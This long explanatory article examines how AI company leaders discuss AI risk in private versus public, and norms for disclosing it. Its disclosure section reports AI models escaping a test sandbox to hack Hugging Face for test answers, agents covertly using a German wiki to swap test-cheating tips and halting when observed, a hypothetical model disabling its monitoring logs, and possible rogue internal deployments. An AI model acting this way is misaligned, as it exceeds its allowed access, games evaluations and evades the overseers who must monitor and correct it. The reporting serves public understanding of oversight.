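# What AI developers and executives say about AI risk in private and in public, and the norms for disclosing it

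## Who knows about AI risk, and to whom they can tell it

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and work on a task for hours without human direction. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some people who run or work at these companies think the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or very large damage. Some also see an extinction risk, meaning a chance that all humans die.

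AI developers and executives have talked about AI risk in essays, interviews and testimony, and also in emails, staff meetings and group chats that outsiders rarely see. They are sometimes blunter in private. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times article in The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that "it's what we've all been saying" and "it's just public-facing now".

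Disclosure norms are the shared expectations and legal rules about what risk information a company or its staff must share, with whom and when. These norms are new and incomplete for AI, so whether a risk is disclosed still depends largely on who knows about it and whom they dare to tell.

### What only insiders can see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for policymakers, lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: which data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. The leading companies also use systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Outside scientists cannot simply build a copy of a frontier model to check for themselves, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

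Outsiders probably know least about how companies use their models in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines models that companies use in their own research to write training code, generate training data and test other models. An outsider would want to know how long such a model runs without a human stepping in, or what share of its changes to the training process an expert reviews, but can't learn either from the public product. Companies have reasons to withhold this information. Rivals could learn where a company is using its computing power, and attackers could learn how its safeguards work. A company that admits to light human oversight may also attract regulators and bad press, which is a much worse reason for silence. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing summaries and giving the details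 to trusted third parties would solve most of these problems, though they concede that some worry about reputation would remain.

Outsiders may come to know even less about AI risk if companies stop releasing their most capable models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers were asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and some participants noted pressures against secrecy, since companies need revenue and like to boast, and insiders leak. Anthropic, for example, published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it.

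Insiders do not always know about AI incidents at their own company either. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

### Speakers and audiences

What people at an AI company know about risk, and how freely they can discuss it, depends on their role. Executives mostly see summaries, but they can change what the company does. They also find it hard to speak as private individuals, because an offhand remark on a podcast can reach investors and regulators within an hour. An employee may see the raw evidence, usually on one narrow matter, but could lose their job for speaking out. The company itself makes statements through blog posts, securities filings and system cards (reports published with a new model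 that describe its tests, risks and safeguards). Engineers, lawyers and press officers all contribute to these texts, so the result may not match what any one of them believes.

The possible audiences for information about AI risk are colleagues, management and the board, regulators or outside evaluators, investors, and the public. An invented example shows what can happen to a test result as it passes through them. Suppose a company's testers run an unreleased model 40 times on a simulated company network, with the model's safeguards off. The model takes over the network in six runs, and in two of those it first switches off the logging that lets the testers watch it. The testers then repeat the 40 runs with the safeguards on, and the model never manages to take over the network.

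| Audience | What reaches them |
|---|---|
| Colleagues | "Six out of 40, and twice it killed our logs first. I can't explain that. I wouldn't ship this." |
| Management and board | "15% success with safeguards off. Monitoring gap found; fix due before launch." |
| Regulator or outside evaluator | A risk summary with the 15% figure and a blacked-out paragraph on monitoring |
| Investors | "Our models may behave in unexpected ways, which could harm our business." |
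| The public | "With safeguards on, the model failed in all 40 runs." |

Every line in the table is true, and some of the omissions are sensible. Customers will use the version with safeguards, and a full account of the six successes might help a criminal. A careful reader of the public line can work out that zero successes in 40 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%. But no reader outside the company can work out that the model switched off the logs, which bears on whether anyone would notice next time. That detail started to disappear at the second step, when a manager described puzzling behavior as a bug with a due date. The tester's opinion, "I wouldn't ship this", was dropped at the same step.

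METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the use of AI inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets could be published, and METR then wrote the public version. Its main finding was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would have been hard to shut down.

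The companies had no veto over the public report, but they could redact their own information or drop out without any announcement. METR admits that the report lost some "interesting pieces of color" as a result. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these terms makes them easier to trust, but it learned more than it could pass on. This trade-off between access and disclosure will not go away soon, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, expects non-public information to become more important over time.

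### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in an environment cut off from the internet. The models got out and, without any human telling them to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this over several days, in search of the answers to their test.

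Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, as *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) confirms. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts and had informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

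OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had told the public about the damage five days before OpenAI disclosed the cause.

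OpenAI's account kept changing after that. Its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later the company added that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The most important addition came on 26 August, when *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet, as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant.

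Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew in May. According to the company, one team knew, but the people making the decisions did not. Both descriptions fit the same facts. They differ on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's, which matters for assigning blame or writing a rule.

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives a more general warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the New York Times's reporting. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and needs to move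 faster on security. The employees seem to have been right about the monitoring. In its August account, OpenAI concedes that its monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had hacked three companies during tests. But OpenAI disclosed the most incidents. In mid-September it published six more, along with what *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) describes as plans for a disclosure framework.

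Judging by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of the six on 25 May, nearly four months before disclosing them. The company has since promised to report incidents sooner, even before it has fixed the behaviour.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

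### Beliefs, findings and policy positions

"Agents reached the internet on 26 May" is a factual finding that logs can confirm or refute. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, stated a belief about risk when he wrote in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Logs can't settle whether he is right. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, took a policy position when she said that AI companies needed to "slow down".

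People can disclose any one of these without disclosing the others. An executive who gives a probability of disaster on a podcast has revealed nothing about last week's test results. A system card can contain many pages of results and nothing about how worried its writers are. According to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026), more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a July petition for tools to pace AI development. They did not have to agree on the odds of catastrophe to sign it.

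It is easy to accuse someone of hypocrisy on thin evidence. A chief executive who privately fears extinction from AI and publicly opposes a particular safety bill may just think it is a bad bill. But an executive who tells friends that the danger is grave and tells a legislature that it is negligible is making contradictory claims about the same thing.

### Dissent, whistleblowing and leaking

Hubinger's post was open dissent, or close to it, because he wrote under his own name while still employed and revealed no secrets. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger learned through one's work to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives fit that description, although nobody outside the company heard of it at the time. Companies generally want such reports to stay internal, and OpenAI promises in its *Raising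 Concerns Policy* (2026) to protect staff who make them in good faith.

Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential information, usually to a journalist and usually anonymously. An act can be both leaking and whistleblowing, and the law may treat it quite differently depending on who received the information.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board to swap tips for cheating on tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

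OpenAI told Gizmodo that claims of its legal team discouraging an investigation were false. This denial does not address the employees' complaint in Nolan's account, which was about executives and silence. Readers cannot question anonymous sources, but the researchers had separately noticed that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that somebody at the company knew.

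The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. US Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, and no US law required it to disclose this one.

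Much of the dispute over AI companies' candour is about whether their leaders said things in private that they did not say in public, what leads private concerns to become public, and what a company should have to disclose, and to whom, before a victim or a newspaper reveals it.

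## What company leaders have said in private and in public

Most of what outsiders know about AI leaders' private views comes from one lawsuit. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The case went before a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. By then, years of the founders' correspondence were online in court filings and on OpenAI's blog. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects much of it in date order.

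Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI with several others in December 2015. They wrote to each other mostly about money, hiring and who would be in charge, but also about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as a human, and what would happen if the wrong people built it first. Few records this full have come out of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, so much more is known about what OpenAI's founders said in private than about what other company leaders said.

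### Altman in 2015

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that funds startups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a post on his personal blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought that a system pursuing some other goal might need the resources people live on, and might wipe them out, out of indifference rather than malice. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

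Altman's follow-up, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, was about what governments should do. He asked for a new US agency and for companies to regularly show it what their systems could do. He also suggested safeguards, such as doing the most advanced work on computers with no network connection. He wanted rules that slowed innovation as little as possible, and he thought US companies were so far ahead that they would keep their lead under a little regulation.

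On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to develop it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He added that the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

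The email adds little to what Altman's blog said about the danger, but it does contain his plan to help build the technology. Blog readers knew only that he feared it and wanted the state to watch whoever built it. Altman himself may not have known in February that he would become one of the builders.

A month later Altman and Musk discussed a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for rules on AI. Altman proposed to wait until the new lab was under way and then release the letter himself, and he offered to leave Musk's name off it. "Agree on all," Musk replied. This is the clearest case in the emails of leaders holding back a warning for the sake of a project, although it is normal in politics to choose when to make a public statement, and Altman expected more people to back the letter once it was out.

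Altman also voiced his fears publicly that summer, joking in the same month that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be some great companies first. The journalist Garrison Lovely includes the remark in a compilation of technology executives' statements about extinction.

### Altman in the Senate

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Altman about the worst case for AI, and he answered, "Lights out for all of us."

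On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's own sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him, and talked about jobs. When senators pressed him on his worst fear, he said that the industry could do the world significant harm, but otherwise "mostly avoided specifics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Later that month he signed a public statement that named extinction as a risk. Altman's fears were therefore on the public record, but he gave a weaker version of them to the senators who asked him directly.

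Altman's policy proposal was much stronger. In the opening statement in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he suggests "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. He had future models in mind, and told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools vastly outweighed the risks. He seems to have said much the same in private. That May, the software company Humanloop published notes of a conversation in which Altman favoured regulating future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate the current ones. Humanloop later took the notes down at OpenAI's request, according to Lovely.

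Altman sounded calmer by the autumn of 2023. That November he told an interviewer that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and told a panel in San Francisco that AI needed no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations". The only risk he named in a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, was disruption to jobs.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises this as Altman rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release, which is broader than what Cruz asked. Senator Brian Schatz asked next whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no. He said he thought "some policy is good", but had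 become more afraid of policy going too far.

A licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman had volunteered the idea in 2023. He could answer that he never wanted a heavy-handed version. Even so, the two transcripts are strong evidence that he had changed his mind about policy, or at least about what to say about it. He had openly changed one of his premises. In 2015 he thought the American lead was big enough to withstand some regulation, but in 2025 he told Cruz that the lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Cruz and Schatz didn't ask whether he had also changed his mind about the danger.

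By September 2026 Altman was again praising government review, provided it was voluntary. OpenAI had let the Trump administration examine its Astra model before release, and he expected such work with governments to become more important. He said in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected Congress to act after his 2023 testimony. He also criticised both "doomerism" used to pursue power or control and optimism that ignores the risks.

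### What OpenAI's founders feared

Musk has been warning about AI for more than a decade, and his private warnings closely match his public ones. Testifying in 2026, he said he had met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI". He also repeated a story, recounted in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines that might one day be conscious. Musk was testifying in support of his own claim for damages, so the story served his interests, but he had told it many times before the lawsuit.

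Musk was more specific in his emails about whom he feared. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind, the AI lab that Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later a New York Times journalist asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), who had called Musk's fears hysterical. Musk drafted a reply that expressed the same fear without naming DeepMind, saying that AI's power should be spread widely and "not controlled by any one company or person".

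By September 2017 some of Musk's co-founders feared that he could gain too much control over AGI. OpenAI needed far more money for computing power, the founders had agreed to create a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman a joint letter. They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they refused to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over.

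The public heard about that quarrel years later. The letter came out in November 2024 as an exhibit to one of Musk's court filings, and OpenAI published it in its own defence that December in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). Both sides retold the story at the trial. Brockman recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge. The 2017 letter to Musk attributes almost the same statement to him, which supports Brockman's account. Altman testified to a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, and Musk suggested passing it to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports this as sworn testimony, but it is a defendant's recollection of an opponent's remark from nearly nine years earlier.

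OpenAI's founders differed most from their public image on openness. In a joint interview with Musk in December 2015, Altman argued that many AIs controlled by many people could contain the occasional bad actor. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes that interview and attacks the idea. Someone whose name is redacted in the court papers then sent the post to Musk and warned him that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. The worry was that publishing everything would help whoever had the most hardware and the fewest scruples if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one.

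Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

An email from that March makes this look less bad. A fact-checker from Wired had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology at once. So less than three months after discussing the plan to share less, the founders were willing to tell a magazine about it, although they left out the part about recruitment.

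Brockman expressed his own fears most clearly in an email of 31 January 2018, after Musk had told him that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He was also confident about safety, telling Musk that only OpenAI was on course to solve it within three years, "at least in broad strokes". That April, OpenAI published a charter in which it warned of a race that would leave too little time for safety precautions.

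### Reading other people's email

These documents became public because they helped one side in a dispute. OpenAI published its selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company all along, and it blacked out some passages. Its copy of Brockman's 2018 email, for example, redacts one suggested board member. The copy in the *OpenAI Email Archives* keeps Brockman's claim that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, the industry body she headed, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark has nothing to do with AI risk, but it shows that OpenAI's version leaves out more than names.

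The founders also wanted things from each other, so even their private messages may not have been candid. In July 2017, while asking Musk for money to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000, Sutskever told him that within as little as four years, given the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". None of the predictions in that message came true on schedule, including that robotics would be completely solved within three years and that OpenAI would have a full solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an AI system.

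Altman's email of May 2015 was also a pitch, sent to Musk, who already feared Google. Altman's private messages could be very warm when he needed them to be. In February 2023, when Musk was attacking OpenAI in public, Altman texted him "You're my hero" before telling him how much the attacks hurt, according to pre-trial documents reported by Fortune (2026). An email to a rich donor may be less guarded than Senate testimony, but it is still written to influence its reader.

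People also leave things out of emails. In their letter of September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had kept their concerns from Musk and Altman because they were "afraid of harming the relationship". If they had made the final commitment to the deal that they were considering the day before, the archive would now make them look content with Musk's terms. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his thoughts on fundraising and hardware in an email and suggested talking in person, and it is not known how many conversations about risk were also kept out of email.

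### Amodei, Hassabis and Stuart Russell

There are almost no private statements from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to compare with his public ones. Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the 2015 blog posts, which shows that he was part of the discussion but not what he thought.

In October 2023 Amodei publicly put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. That figure covers people misusing AI and societies failing to cope with it, as well as the AI itself going wrong. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how good the future could be, written partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". When an interviewer asked a month later for his current probability of doom, he said that he had never liked the phrase, that companies should measure risks as they come up, and that the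 last thing anyone wanted was to slow down. Lovely, who thinks Amodei is more worried than any other leader except Musk, found the change of emphasis notable. But Amodei did not withdraw his estimate, and any judgement of him would also have to consider two years of later statements, up to an essay in September 2026.

The evidence on Hassabis is second-hand. The journalist Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that DeepMind's founders refused to sell their lab to Zuckerberg without a guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee any AGI. If he is right, this is better evidence than most of the emails, because the founders were prepared to lose a buyer over that guarantee.

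The other evidence comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) as Musk's expert witness on 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes from the transcript. Russell said he had talked to many people about the danger of companies racing to AGI and nobody had contradicted him. He said one of them, whom he identified only as the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had much the same concerns about being in "a race that they couldn't pull out of".

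Russell's account is hearsay, meaning one person's report of what another said outside court. He was under oath and had little reason to invent the conversation, but Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, and he was paraphrasing a man who agreed with him. Hassabis is on record elsewhere as accepting that AI could cause extinction. Russell adds the claim that Hassabis felt unable to stop, which would matter because Hassabis runs one of the companies in the race, but Russell's word alone is weak evidence for it.

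Russell also listed Amodei, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among experts whose estimates of extinction risk were in the same range as one economist's 25%. He was citing widely quoted figures, not private remarks, and they don't all measure the same thing, since Amodei's covers more than extinction. His main point, that the risk is far higher than humanity would accept, still holds. He thinks the acceptable risk is about 1 in 100 million per year. Even a 10% risk spread evenly over a century is roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, about 100,000 times higher.

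In a motion to keep Russell out of the trial, OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* relays an objection from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Russell in 2023 and that OpenAI's own charter warns about a race. The Midas Project isn't neutral, because OpenAI had served it with a sweeping subpoena in the same case, but the objection is fair. Lawyers write motions to win, and Altman may never have used those adjectives himself, but his company used them in federal court to describe a fear that he had publicly endorsed.

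The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let Russell testify but barred him from discussing extinction. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep the jury from hearing about risks that scientists accept. She replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Her main reason for the limit was that the case was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and she did not want a trial about the safety of AI.

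The jury therefore heard milder testimony from Russell than he had given in his deposition. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he talked about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, and the huge advantage the first company to reach AGI would have. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reports that he also mentioned cyberattacks and misalignment, which is AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend.

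Musk largely got around the restriction. Earlier in the trial he had said that AI could "kill everyone", and he told the jury that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. The judge told the lawyers that Musk was building a company in "the exact same space" despite these risks. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that this applied to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

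### The heads of the larger technology companies

Most of the industry's richest executives have never talked about AI risk the way Altman or Musk have. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), also by Lovely, reviews their statements and finds that Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company to say outright that AI could end humanity.

Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. By April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised shareholders astonishing benefits from AI in 2024 and did not mention extinction. When a television interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about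 the risk of extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not comment on extinction itself.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft has given two rather different answers about AI risk. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and said the way to avoid it was to keep humans unambiguously in charge. In June he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed the extinction statement weeks before.

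Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models. He told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI, and compared it to a microwave oven. Yet he told an audience in the same period that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. In September 2026 he told ministers at a G20 meeting that the worst outcome would be to miss out on AI and be "left behind".

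The views of Google's leaders are harder to determine. Pichai told 60 Minutes in April 2023 that the downside of AI was humanity losing control of it. The broadcast then presented this as a point about fake images, and it's unclear whether he meant something broader. Several people who have heard Larry Page speak in private say he thinks AI could replace humanity, as Altman feared in 2015, and regards efforts to prevent this as "sentimental nonsense".

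Nobody has published private statements by most of these executives, so their cheerfulness may or may not be sincere. Zuckerberg is a partial exception. Metz's *Genius Makers* describes a dinner in 2014 at which he and several Facebook researchers tried to persuade Musk that a few misguided people had warped his views on AI. Zuckerberg took the same position in interviews. But Metz writes that he also had a motive he did not make public, which was to stop lawmakers from thinking that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

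### Four patterns

A leader might keep a concern private and voice it later, voice it early and soften it as the company grows, say the same thing throughout, or sound more alarmed in public than in private. The evidence for some of these patterns is much better than for others.

| Leader | Private evidence on risk | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | His own emails, mainly from 2015 | Voiced early, softened from late 2023 |
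| Musk | His own emails, 2016–2018; sworn testimony | Same alarm throughout |
| Brockman | His own emails, 2016–2018 | Fear of a race, private in January 2018 and public by April |
| Sutskever | His own emails, 2016–2017 | Undecided; too few public statements from those years to compare |
| Amodei | Almost none | Softer in 2024 than in 2023; later years undecided |
| Hassabis | Russell's hearsay and a book | Undecided |
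| Zuckerberg | A book's account of one dinner | Same dismissal throughout |
| Nadella, Bezos, Jassy, Cook, Huang | None | Undecided; public reassurance only |

Altman fits the softening pattern, but less neatly than his critics suggest. He talked about "lights out" and signed the extinction statement in the first half of 2023, when OpenAI was already famous and backed by Microsoft. He has also explained why he sounds calmer, saying in December 2024 that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less, and that many of the safety concerns belonged to a later stage, superintelligence. That could be an honest change of view or a convenient one, and the emails that might have helped to settle the question were written years before it.

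Musk's message has been consistent, but he has not always acted in line with it. He warned that no single person should control AGI, yet he asked for control of OpenAI and later founded a competitor that he admits carries a safety risk. This doesn't prove he is insincere, since someone who truly feared DeepMind might well want to run the alternative. It does mean that a leader's statements, even when consistent, are weak evidence of how that leader will act.

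No leader's record clearly shows that they hid a deep fear of AI for years and then admitted it publicly. Some individual concerns, however, did stay private before becoming public. For example, Sutskever and Brockman's fear of a Musk dictatorship stayed private for seven years, until Musk's lawsuit revealed it.

The last pattern matters most to people who suspect that the warnings are marketing, because they would expect leaders to laugh in private at the dangers they describe to the press. No email showing OpenAI's founders doing this has surfaced. An employee at one of the leading companies, who had privately discussed extinction risk with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that the concern was usually genuine, but this is one anonymous person's account of colleagues.

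The best evidence for the suspicion is a heading in Brockman's January 2018 email. He put his remarks about safety and refusing to race under "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He evidently saw that caring about safety was good for OpenAI's reputation, but he also seems to have cared about safety itself. The founders promised more openness in public than they believed in privately, and Sutskever gave the reason when he wrote that sharing everything was good for recruitment.

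## Why leaders voice concern or withhold it

Recruitment gives AI executives a reason to talk about danger. Some of the researchers they want most are worried about catastrophic risk and can choose between several employers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. He is praising his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. However, it rewards a reputation for caution, which a company could have without being frank about its recent test results.

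### Investors, regulators and courts

Investors mostly push executives towards silence. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a fund manager who had met the company wanted Amodei to stop frightening everybody, according to HK01's *屢發AI末世論 Anthropic上市前夕 傳要CEO轉口風免嚇壞市場*, which relays reporting by The Information. One large investor thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A director suggested promoting AI's good uses, such as drug discovery, as Microsoft and Meta had done when they grew quickly. Amodei refused, arguing that ordinary technology publicity did not suit a risk to human survival. Later, during the World Cup, Anthropic ran television advertisements that opened with gravestones.

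Anthropic was more conventional when it was selling shares. *Growth-slowdown dynamics*, by Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues, cites three people familiar with the pitch and reports that in some investor meetings the company talked about its biology research and the potential to cure diseases. Days before the listing, Amodei told JPMorgan's chief executive that Anthropic was "very paranoid" about safety, but he presented this as good business, saying it had steered the company towards corporate customers and coding tools (The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*).

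The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that investors would demand a substantial discount if the safety warnings were true, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion, though the warnings may have lowered the price. The pressure on leaders to withhold concern may well grow now that the shares trade daily. Each of the seven co-founders owns a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A remark that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost each of them at least $2 billion on paper.

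Altman used the same conflict to explain why OpenAI was staying private. He said that going public during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*). He may mean it, but the decision was also convenient, because OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027 (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). The same article treats an earlier remark of his on the subject as a dig at his rival.

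Whether executives voice concern about AI risk can depend on whether they want regulation. Lovely thinks fear of regulation may be the main reason leaders have toned down their warnings. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Executives who want a law, however, have to explain why it is needed. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, a proposal that would be hard to defend if he called the technology safe.

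AI companies that need the US administration's goodwill now have a reason to sound hopeful rather than voice concern. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump described the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Later that month he gathered technology leaders at the White House and reached an accord with them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", though Amodei credits the accord with backing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

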